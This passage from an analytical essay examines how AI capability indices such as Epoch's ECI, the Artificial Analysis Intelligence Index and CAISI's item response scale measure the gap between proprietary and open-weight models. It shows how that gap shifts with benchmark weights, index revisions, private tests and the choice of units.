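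The ECI's fit typically misses a benchmark score by 10 percentage points, which is equivalent to about four ECI points for a mid-range score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. That is small compared with the 48 points between GPT-4, at 126 in the older data, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues reported set a record of 174 in November 2026. But it can be more than the whole gap between two leading models. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the error if the misses are unrelated, but reduces it less if a model is consistently better at one kind of task.

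### What the common factor leaves out

Burnham's second component shows a consistent difference of that sort. It gives large positive weights to benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, such as The Agent Company (office work), OSWorld (operating a computer) and the Factorio Learning Environment (building factories in a video game). Its largest negative weights are on VideoMME and VPCT, which test vision, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest scores on this component, which Burnham named "Claudiness", were all from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

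This second component was only borderline significant when he compared it with components from random data. He had also filled in each model's missing scores using the five models most similar to it. For Claude models, these often included other Claude models, which could have made their shared profile look more consistent than it was. He still takes the component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because it matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding.

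The *residuals* of the item response fit, meaning the differences between actual and predicted scores, support the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things.

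Removing the first component creates some patterns in the residuals by arithmetic alone. After removing it from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the ten correlations between the residuals averaged −0.24 and that seven were negative, and took this as a sign of specialization beneath the general factor. But his first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's residuals must add up to nearly zero. If the residuals vary about equally across benchmarks, that alone forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative: two tests of hard maths and science, and school-level maths with short coding problems.

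Zhu's test avoids this difficulty by checking predictions. He hid each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors also gave better predictions for most of the eight other benchmarks. They beat the single average with linear prediction methods, which worked best overall, but did worse than it with methods based on decision trees. A standard test for the number of factors supports only one in Zhu's data. One number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, and the remaining differences are small but probably real.

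A small remainder can affect the index through its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. In Burnham's analysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five most Claude-like models and GPT-5 is among the five least. If new agentic benchmarks reduced the estimated distance between the anchors by 10%, an 8-point gap between two other models would become 8.9 points.

### Fitting several abilities at once

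An item response model can have more than one ability. In a *multidimensional* model, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) defines it, each test-taker has a list of abilities and each item has a matching list of *loadings*, which determine how much each ability counts. With two abilities, the expected score can take the form

score = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the loadings and d is the difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has loadings of 1 and 0.5 and a difficulty of 0. A model with abilities of 1 and 0 is expected to score 73%, and so is a model with abilities of 0 and 2. One ability can make up for another here, as in a weighted average, but the two models will get different scores on a benchmark with different loadings.

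The data often don't determine what the abilities are. If "coding" and "maths" describe a set of AI models well, then "the average of coding and maths" and "coding minus maths" describe it equally well, because either pair can be calculated from the other. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) raises a related objection, that factors extracted from the data and named afterward are a product of the analysis rather than a hypothesis the data could reject. The alternative is to decide beforehand which questions belong to which ability.

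#### Four abilities, with people on the same scale

The outside team that extended the Epoch index to four abilities in 2026 wanted to include people as well as AI models. A single scale handles this badly because no single ordering of people and models fits both ARC-AGI and GPQA Diamond. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, which were long difficult for AI models. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, skilled generalists score 22%, experts 81% and the best model in the team's data about 95%.

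The team entered nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts, and allowed for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the team added two assumptions. The first was that some of the human groups could be ranked, for example that a committee of experts is at least as good as one expert at everything. The second was a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last.

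The four resulting abilities were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work, and one that mostly reflected old question-answering tests. In most runs, as of late August 2026, the best AI models were ahead of every human group in science, about level with skilled generalists in agentic work, and behind experts on abstract puzzles.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. This is strong evidence against putting people and AI models on a single scale. It is weaker evidence against using one number to compare AI developers, because AI models differ far less from one another in their strengths than they do from humans, and some of the improvement may come from the human data. The assumption about model families also makes a lead harder to measure, since a new model with few results is scored partly on its predecessor's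 results.

Results on single questions make it possible to estimate many more abilities. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models, using a table that links questions to the abilities they require. They tested the method on pairs of questions not used in the estimation, one that a model got right and one it got wrong. The method gave the first a higher chance of success 80–89% of the time within a benchmark and 77–86% across benchmarks. Detailed profiles are evidently feasible where such data exist, although these results don't show how much worse the predictions would have been with a single mathematical ability.

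### Whether the factor is what people mean by capability

The third premise is the hardest to test. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test because the index is meant to capture a broad capability useful across many tasks. Human intelligence scores are respected in large part because they predict outcomes outside the tests, such as job performance and educational attainment. AI indices have much less evidence of this kind. Predicting time horizons is only a first step, because they come from another set of test tasks.

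In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. Those two could still be the best of the six, so the index may rank the models correctly, but a top score is not enough to show that a model can do a particular job.

*ADELE technical blog* raises the more basic objection that the factors researchers find depend on the tests they include. One study it cites found a single general factor, while another found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. As with the ECI's implicit weights, a set of tests dominated by maths and coding may leave out something that matters to a teacher or a nurse. People also want different things from a model, and that can change who is ahead.

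#### A lead that reverses with the weights

Suppose the leader scores 160 in coding and 150 in maths, and the follower scores 150 and 158. If coding has a weight of w and maths has the rest, then

leader's score = 160w + 150(1 − w) = 150 + 10w

follower's score = 150w + 158(1 − w) = 158 − 8w

leader's gap over the follower = 18w − 8

The gap is zero when w is 8/18, or about 0.44.

| Weight on coding | Leader | Follower | Gap |
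|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150.0 | 158.0 | −8.0 |
| 25% | 152.5 | 156.0 | −3.5 |
| 50% | 155.0 | 154.0 | +1.0 |
| 75% | 157.5 | 152.0 | +5.5 |
| 100% | 160.0 | 150.0 | +10.0 |

Changing the set of benchmarks can also reverse a ranking, even if no one chooses a weight. With five coding and five maths benchmarks weighted equally, the leader is ahead by one point. Adding two maths benchmarks lowers coding's weight from 1/2 to 5/12 and puts the follower ahead by half a point.

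The tipping point also depends on how each subject is scaled. If maths scores were multiplied by 1.5, the follower's advantage there would be 12 points instead of 8, and coding would need a weight of more than 55% for the leader to stay ahead. If one model were better at both subjects, no choice of weights or stretching could reverse the order.

The leading model can change with the skill being measured. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in maths, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Claude's 167. Someone choosing a model only for programming would have reason to prefer Claude, despite its lower general score.

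### Scores for separate subjects

Lee's subject scores come from versions of the ECI that use only some of its benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the calculation fixes each benchmark's difficulty and slope at their values in the general index. It then re-estimates each model's capability from its results in one subject, and rescales the estimates to the general index's two anchors. This last step uses the older least-squares method.

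Subject scores use the general scale, so if a model scores 160 in maths and 155 overall, its maths results are what Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general scores would predict. Most did worse than predicted in maths, but the shortfall had shrunk to one point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

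The link to the general scale also prevents comparisons of long-run progress between subjects. Suppose all developers' models began improving twice as fast in maths as in other subjects. The general fit would account for this mostly by giving the maths benchmarks different difficulties and slopes, so the maths index would rise at about the same pace as the general one. The subject indices can show one developer gaining on others in maths, or a sudden jump by one model, but not whether AI as a whole is advancing faster in maths than in coding.

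Cybersecurity needs a separate procedure because the general index has almost no benchmarks for it. Epoch adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks and fits them together with the rest, again using the older method. Mantell and Stewart reported that, on this index, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was about level with the best proprietary models of six to seven months earlier. The average lag on the general index was four months, but that figure covers January to May, so the longer lag in cybersecurity may not be entirely due to the subject.

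### Averages and their parts

Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, objects to combining benchmark results at all. He works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, where he has argued for "no averaging across our evaluation suite" when presenting them, because an average can hide a dramatic difference on one benchmark. On the Intelligence Index, for example, a model that lost 40 percentage points on a benchmark with a weight of 5% would lose only two points overall. He also notes that a single score hides the flaws of individual benchmarks, such as SWE-bench drawing nearly three-quarters of its content from one software project, Django.

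Lambert concedes he has no obvious improvement to offer, which is the main difficulty with his position. Someone who has to choose one model, or decide whether a rival country is catching up, must weigh the results somehow. Google's announcement of Gemini 3 listed nineteen benchmarks. Without a published index, each reader of such a table chooses their own weights, which nobody else can examine. Averaging also reduces noise, as the time-horizon comparison showed.

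A publisher can report an overall score together with its components. Artificial Analysis gives individual benchmark results alongside its totals, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists the weights for its profession-specific indices. Epoch lets readers build their own version of the ECI from benchmarks they choose. Zhu also recommends reporting benchmarks separately, and advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time so that general progress doesn't dominate the comparison.

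Publishing the range of weights over which a lead holds would also help. In the coding and maths example, "ahead by one point" would become "ahead if coding counts for more than 44%", and readers could check that condition against their own needs.

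## How the choice of index changes the measured lead

When Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index from version 4.3 to version 5 on October 27, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, to 12 points behind. According to *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026), Claude scored 58 on both versions, while Kimi's score fell from 55 to 46.

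GPT-6 Astra moved the other way. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page showed Kimi at 55 and Astra at 53 under the old version of the index, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi had taken the lead from Astra. Days later, on version 5, Astra was 11 points ahead of Kimi. Raschka keeps the two versions' totals separate in his gallery because a difference between them may come from the tests rather than the models.

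Earlier revisions also changed the measured lead, but by less. In July, Kimi K3 was within 3 points of Claude Fable 5 on version 4.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On version 4.3, Fable 5 scored 50 and K3, by Schock's figures, scored 44, a gap of 6 points.

The rule for which models count as open-weight affected the measured lead more than the revision did. In October, Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Among downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest, with 32 points, 26 behind Claude. On version 4.3, this gap was at most 14 points because Kimi K3 was already downloadable. Moonshot AI released the new weights on November 4, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page now offers them for download. The best downloadable score rose by 14 points that day, although no model had improved.

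The 12-point gap also went out of date quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 65, 19 points above Kimi's October score. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, which matches its distance from October's leaders.

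### Where the nine extra points came from

About half of the index's weight hardly changed. AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 kept their weights, GDP.pdf kept half of its 10%, and the revised AA-Omniscience gives most models scores similar to those from the old version. In version 5, these tests together contributed about 0.9 points or less to Claude's lead, so they probably contributed about as much in version 4.3. The other half of the weight must then account for the change in the lead. If Kimi scored 28% on FrontierCode, the best result for an open-weight model, that half contributed about 2 points to the lead before the revision and 11 after it.

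Within that half, 30% of the index's weight moved from GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR and GDP.pdf to two new benchmarks, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. The other 20% stayed with Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, but both were revised. If neither group of old tests favored Kimi overall, the new benchmarks explain between 4.3 and 6.4 of the nine extra points, and the revised ones explain between 2.6 and 4.7. Narrowing these ranges would require both models' scores on the old tests.

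Counting only the harder questions in a test can widen the gap between two models, even if both would solve all the easier ones. The index counts only 40 hard questions from CritPt, on which Claude scored 61% and Kimi 45%, a difference of 16 percentage points. If both models would also have solved the 30 easier questions, the difference across all 70 would have been 9 points. In that case, leaving out the easier questions would add about 0.7 points to Claude's lead on the index.

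The gap between one model's scores at two effort settings helps show how much of the widening came from this kind of stretching. That gap has nothing to do with open weights, because the developer and the training data are the same. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest settings were 20 points apart on version 4.3 and 29 on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap doubled from 10 points to 20. If the gap between Claude and Kimi had stretched by the same factors, it would have grown from 3 points to between 4.4 and 6.

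The other 6 to 8 points would then reflect Kimi's weakness on the particular tests in the new version. This is a rough estimate, since long reasoning may raise scores more on the new tests than on the old ones, and a 3-point gap between rounded scores is imprecise. But GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, also fell further behind than stretching would predict. It was at most 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra on version 4.3 and 25 behind on version 5.

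#### Did private tests cause the change?

Tests with private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60% of the index's weight. If developers of open-weight models train more heavily on public tests, this change could have exposed it.

The scores give little support to that explanation. FrontierCode accounts for the whole increase in private weight and contributes about 2.7 of the 12 points, or somewhat more if Kimi scored below 28%. Claude's largest known leads over Kimi were 31 percentage points on HLE-Diamond and 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which is private. Claude led by 16 points on CritPt, which is private.

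Terminal-Bench 4.0 fits the explanation better. Artificial Analysis lists it as not private, and it is the one test on which Kimi beat every other model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gain over Kimi K3 on this test could come from training aimed at the benchmark. It could also come from a real improvement in terminal work, since Kimi K3.1 Pro scored four times as high as Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

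### Public and private benchmarks

Private tests appear more important in comparisons of many models. One 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first proprietary model the first open-weight model passed each one. They then drew one smoothed trend through the lags on public benchmarks and another through those on private benchmarks, using about 110 lags in total. Both trends were lowest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and rose afterward. Since the two groups share no benchmarks, their agreement suggests that the rise is real.

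The difference between the public and private groups is harder to interpret because they also differ in subject. Seven of the nine public benchmarks consist of maths problems or exam-style questions, such as GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. The private group includes abstract puzzles, unfamiliar machine-learning problems and METR's long software tasks. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning were private, so an unusually long lag in reasoning would look the same as an effect of privacy. The eight private benchmarks also include two versions of ARC-AGI and two parts of FrontierMath, so they provide fewer than eight independent measurements.

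Other weaknesses probably make the private lag look too long. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some private tests were also partly exposed to developers of proprietary models. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, which could have let its models pass thresholds early. The public data vary in quality, and about 70% of the GSM8K scores came from developers' own reports.

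Sometimes a model that might have passed a threshold first had never been tested on the benchmark. The analysts let Claude Opus 4.7 decide how to handle these cases and overruled it in some of them, always to include a lag it had rejected. Longer lags on private tests are still a plausible sign of training aimed at public ones, but subject and hosting could easily account for part of the extra four months.

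### CAISI's estimates

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also used an item response model to estimate a lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI fits the one-parameter model to results on individual tasks, so each task has its own difficulty but all have the same slope. The fit for DeepSeek used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. The five subject areas had equal weight, as did the benchmarks within each area, which keeps a benchmark with hundreds of tasks from dominating one with 30. The fit therefore partly resembles a weighted average, since people chose how much each subject should count.

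On the resulting scale, a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

The measured lead is very different on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. According to CAISI, the model was about as capable on those as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI had committed to its own benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't have picked them for their results.

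Some of CAISI's benchmarks were private, but privacy alone doesn't explain the six-month difference. The large gaps were on the hard benchmarks, whether or not their questions were secret. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 16 percentage points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private software benchmark, and 17 lower on the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. It also scored 14 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cybersecurity benchmark that CAISI describes as public, although that score is partly an estimate. DeepSeek was slightly ahead on the three maths benchmarks, all public, but both models scored above 90% on them.

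CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) repeated the comparison in July. GLM-5.2, released in June, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The lag was two months shorter than in April, but this may not mean that the gap had narrowed, because the new results included no abstract-reasoning benchmark, an area in which DeepSeek had done badly. The near-tie problem also recurred. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about 2 percentage points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks that both took, yet these small differences were enough to match them with proprietary models released four months apart.

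Testing details also affect the measured lead. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the maths benchmarks, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also turned off the American models' system-level safeguards for the capability tests, so refusals had less effect on their scores than they would for ordinary customers.

The Intelligence Index gives shorter lags than CAISI's scale for the same two models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used version 4.1 of the index and found DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind, while CAISI put them about eight and six months behind. Between April and June, the lag therefore grew on the Intelligence Index but shrank on CAISI's scale.

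### Benchmarks that developers report

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers optimize for particular benchmarks or report their results selectively. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading labs had publicly reported a score on it. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, they used only benchmarks from 2024 onward, nine of them optimized-for and ten not. They then used each group separately to estimate every AI model's capability.

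The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, or about 2.9 points on the ECI scale. To test whether chance could explain this difference, the benchmarks were split at random 100 times for each choice of anchor benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so differences this large were fairly common in random splits.

With so few benchmarks, however, the test could have missed a large effect. If the differences from random splits follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 implies a standard error of about 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the test counts differences in one direction or both. The true difference would have to be roughly 0.27 to 0.39 units for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. That is 6.5 to 9 ECI points, about as large as the average lead of proprietary models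 over open-weight ones in 2026.

The test also averages over all developers, while a lead depends on differences between them. If optimization raised a third of the models by 0.36 units and left the rest unchanged, the average would equal the observed 0.12. In that case, a lead between two developers could be wrong by more than 8 ECI points.

This result is consistent with the longer lags on private benchmarks, because the two analyses group benchmarks differently. Ho and colleagues count FrontierMath and ARC-AGI as optimized-for, since labs report scores on them, but both are in the private group of the 17-benchmark analysis. A developer can work hard on the type of problem in a private test without seeing the questions.

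### The lag of an average and the average of lags

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) reports two conflicting trends from one company's data. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, found that open-weight models' lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero around December 3, 2026. The same calculation for 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no change over the period.

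Both can be true, because the index averages scores before anyone measures the lag. Suppose the leader's score on each benchmark rises steadily. If a benchmark has a weight of w, the leader gains r points a month on it and the follower is L months behind, then the follower is rL points behind on that benchmark. On the index, the lag is

index lag = (w₁r₁L₁ + w₂r₂L₂ + …) / (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)

This is also an average of the separate lags, but one that gives more weight to benchmarks on which scores are rising quickly.

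Suppose an index weights four benchmarks equally, and the leader gains 3 points a month on a coding benchmark and 0.5 points a month on each of the other three.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on the coding benchmark | 12 months | 0 months |
| Lag on each of the other three | 3 months | 7 months |
| Average of the four lags | 5.25 months | 5.25 months |
| Lag on the index | 9 months | 2.3 months |

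The follower has caught up in coding and fallen further behind in everything else. Coding makes up two thirds of the leader's progress on the index, so the lag measured on the index drops sharply while the average lag across areas stays the same.

Dborin's data follow this pattern. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags grew moderately. The drop in coding alone would lower the average of the 18 lags by about 0.75 months, but an increase of 0.8 months in each of the other 17 would cancel that out.

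The average of lags has its own bias. On each benchmark, it compares the open-weight model with whichever proprietary model reached that score first. These may be different models, and no customer can use the best of all of them at once. The average can therefore overstate how far the open-weight model is behind any single rival, even when it trails on every benchmark.

The early part of the shrinking trend may also be unreliable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows a similar decline, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it scores old models on the hard tests of version 4.1, where the weakest models all score near the bottom. The analysis excludes one of these, Solar Mini, because it ranked above Mixtral 8x7B and Llama-2-70B, which were stronger. A trend line that starts from such scores can easily have the wrong slope.

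Dborin didn't take the forecast of parity seriously. On December 3, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index.

### Removing benchmarks at random

Another way to test an index is to remove some of its benchmarks and see what changes. Ho and colleagues did this with 100 random selections of benchmarks and measured how fast capability rose in each. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 they found with all the benchmarks, and the 95% interval ran from 0.43 to 0.64.

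These results show that the long-run trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. They are much weaker evidence about leads, because the trend averages over many models and several years, while a lead compares two models or two groups on one day. If removing a benchmark lowers the score of one developer's newest model by three points and raises its rival's by three, the trend will hardly change, but the gap between the two models will change by six points.

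As a rough calculation, suppose two models have been tested on the same ten benchmarks, and the capability implied by each result is typically off by 4 ECI points, as for a mid-range score on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. If the errors are independent, dropping a random half of the benchmarks would typically change the gap between the models by about 1.8 points. That could easily reverse a lead of one or two points but would be too small to reverse an 8-point lead.

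The same test works on the Intelligence Index, where the contributions to Claude's 12-point lead over Kimi are partly known. Removing Terminal-Bench-Science and scaling up the other weights would reduce the lead to 9.7 points. Removing Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi does better, would raise it to at least 13.3. The lead can differ by at least 3.6 points depending on which of the nine benchmarks is dropped.

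Random removal also can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues classified 26 of 41 benchmarks as optimized-for. A random half would usually contain a similar share, so the test would rarely show what the result would be without them. Real indices also aren't revised at random. Artificial Analysis replaced tests that no longer separated the leading models well with harder ones, which changed Claude's lead over Kimi by more than any of these single removals would.

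### Estimates from the same few months

Many organizations published estimates of the lead in the spring and summer of 2026, often for the same models. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026) reported an Intelligence Index score of 54 for that model, 3 points behind the leaders. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported cybersecurity results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) took its figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. The table compares these estimates with the others and includes two rows for the 17-benchmark analysis.

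| Date in 2026 | Index or method | Roster | Model behind | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Intelligence Index 4.0 (Artificial Analysis) | The company's own test runs | Kimi K2.6 | Index points | 3 |
| April 20 | Epoch Capabilities Index | About 40 benchmarks, many sources | Kimi K2.6 | ECI points | 6.1 |
| January–May | Epoch Capabilities Index, daily average | About 40 benchmarks, many sources | Best open-weight | Months; ECI points | 4; 8 |
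| April | Item response model (CAISI) | 16 benchmarks in five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Months | About 8 |
| April | DeepSeek's results, as compared by CAISI | Chosen by DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Months | About 2 |
| April | Intelligence Index 4.1 (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | Artificial Analysis' test runs | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Months | 2.2 |
| Spring | Score thresholds | Nine public benchmarks | Best open-weight | Months | 4–6 |
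| Spring | Score thresholds | Eight private benchmarks | Best open-weight | Months | 8–10 |
| June | Average of lags (Dborin) | 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks | Best open-weight | Months | Just under 5 |
| June | Intelligence Index 4.1 (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | Artificial Analysis' test runs | GLM-5.2 | Months; index points | 3.4; 9 |
| June | Item response model (CAISI) | 15 benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Months | About 6 |
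| June | LiveBench (Bloomberg Intelligence, via ChinaTechNews) | One benchmark suite | Best Chinese | Percent | 6 |
| July | Match on narrow cyber skills (UK AISI, via Clark) | 70 tests | GLM-5.2 | Months | 4.3 |

The lags range from about 2 months to 10. Differences in which models were compared explain some but not most of this range, since the estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone run from about 2 months to about 8. The short estimates for that model come from DeepSeek's own benchmarks and the Intelligence Index, and the 8-month estimate comes from a government suite that includes some private tests.

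Separate evaluators agree most on cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier, but UK AISI found a somewhat longer lag on attacks that take many steps.

In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best open-weight model with the leading proprietary models on three measures. The open-weight model was 3 points behind on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, 5 points behind on the ECI and 4.4 months behind on METR's time horizons. The last figure comes from Mozilla's own fit to METR's data. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks proprietary models could handle doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is therefore 0.8 doublings, which implies that the leading proprietary models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could.

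Mozilla found a doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models. At that rate, they would need 3.1 months to reach the proprietary models' current level, so the 4.4-month lag is not a forecast of how long they will take to catch up.

### Gaps expressed as percentages

Newspapers often report the lead as a percentage. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, the gap between Chinese and American models averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September, and cited Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7% in March.

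These numbers don't share a unit, because a percentage of a score depends on where the scale puts its zero. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro had an ECI score of 159.4 and Kimi K2.6 had 151.6, which is 4.9% lower. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the same two estimates would be about 3.05 and 2.72, a gap of 10.8%. Elo ratings have the same problem. If the leader has a rating of 1500, a rival 2.7% lower is about 40 points behind and would lose 56% of their direct comparisons.

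A percentage lead on a benchmark depends on whether one counts successes or failures, even though the score has a natural zero, when a model fails every task. If the leader solves 95% of the tasks and the follower solves 6% fewer, the follower solves 89.3%. The follower then fails 10.7% of the tasks and the leader fails 5%, so the follower fails more than twice as often. If the leader solves 50% and the follower again solves 6% fewer, the follower fails only 6% more often. A percentage lead can also shrink because the benchmark is saturating and the leader has few unsolved tasks left.

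The choice of test matters more than any of this. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of about 3% after the release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September. In late October, an updated version of that model scored 32 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 45% below Claude Opus 5.5's 58. A stronger leading model may explain some of the difference between the two gaps, but most of it must come from the tests, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to Claude grew from 5% to 21% when only the version of the index changed.

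Partial credit can have a similar effect within a single benchmark. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, and gives credit for each stage they reach. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. The strongest models reached the most serious stage, running any code the attacker wants on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 never reached it, so counting only that stage would give it a score of zero, 100% below the strongest models.
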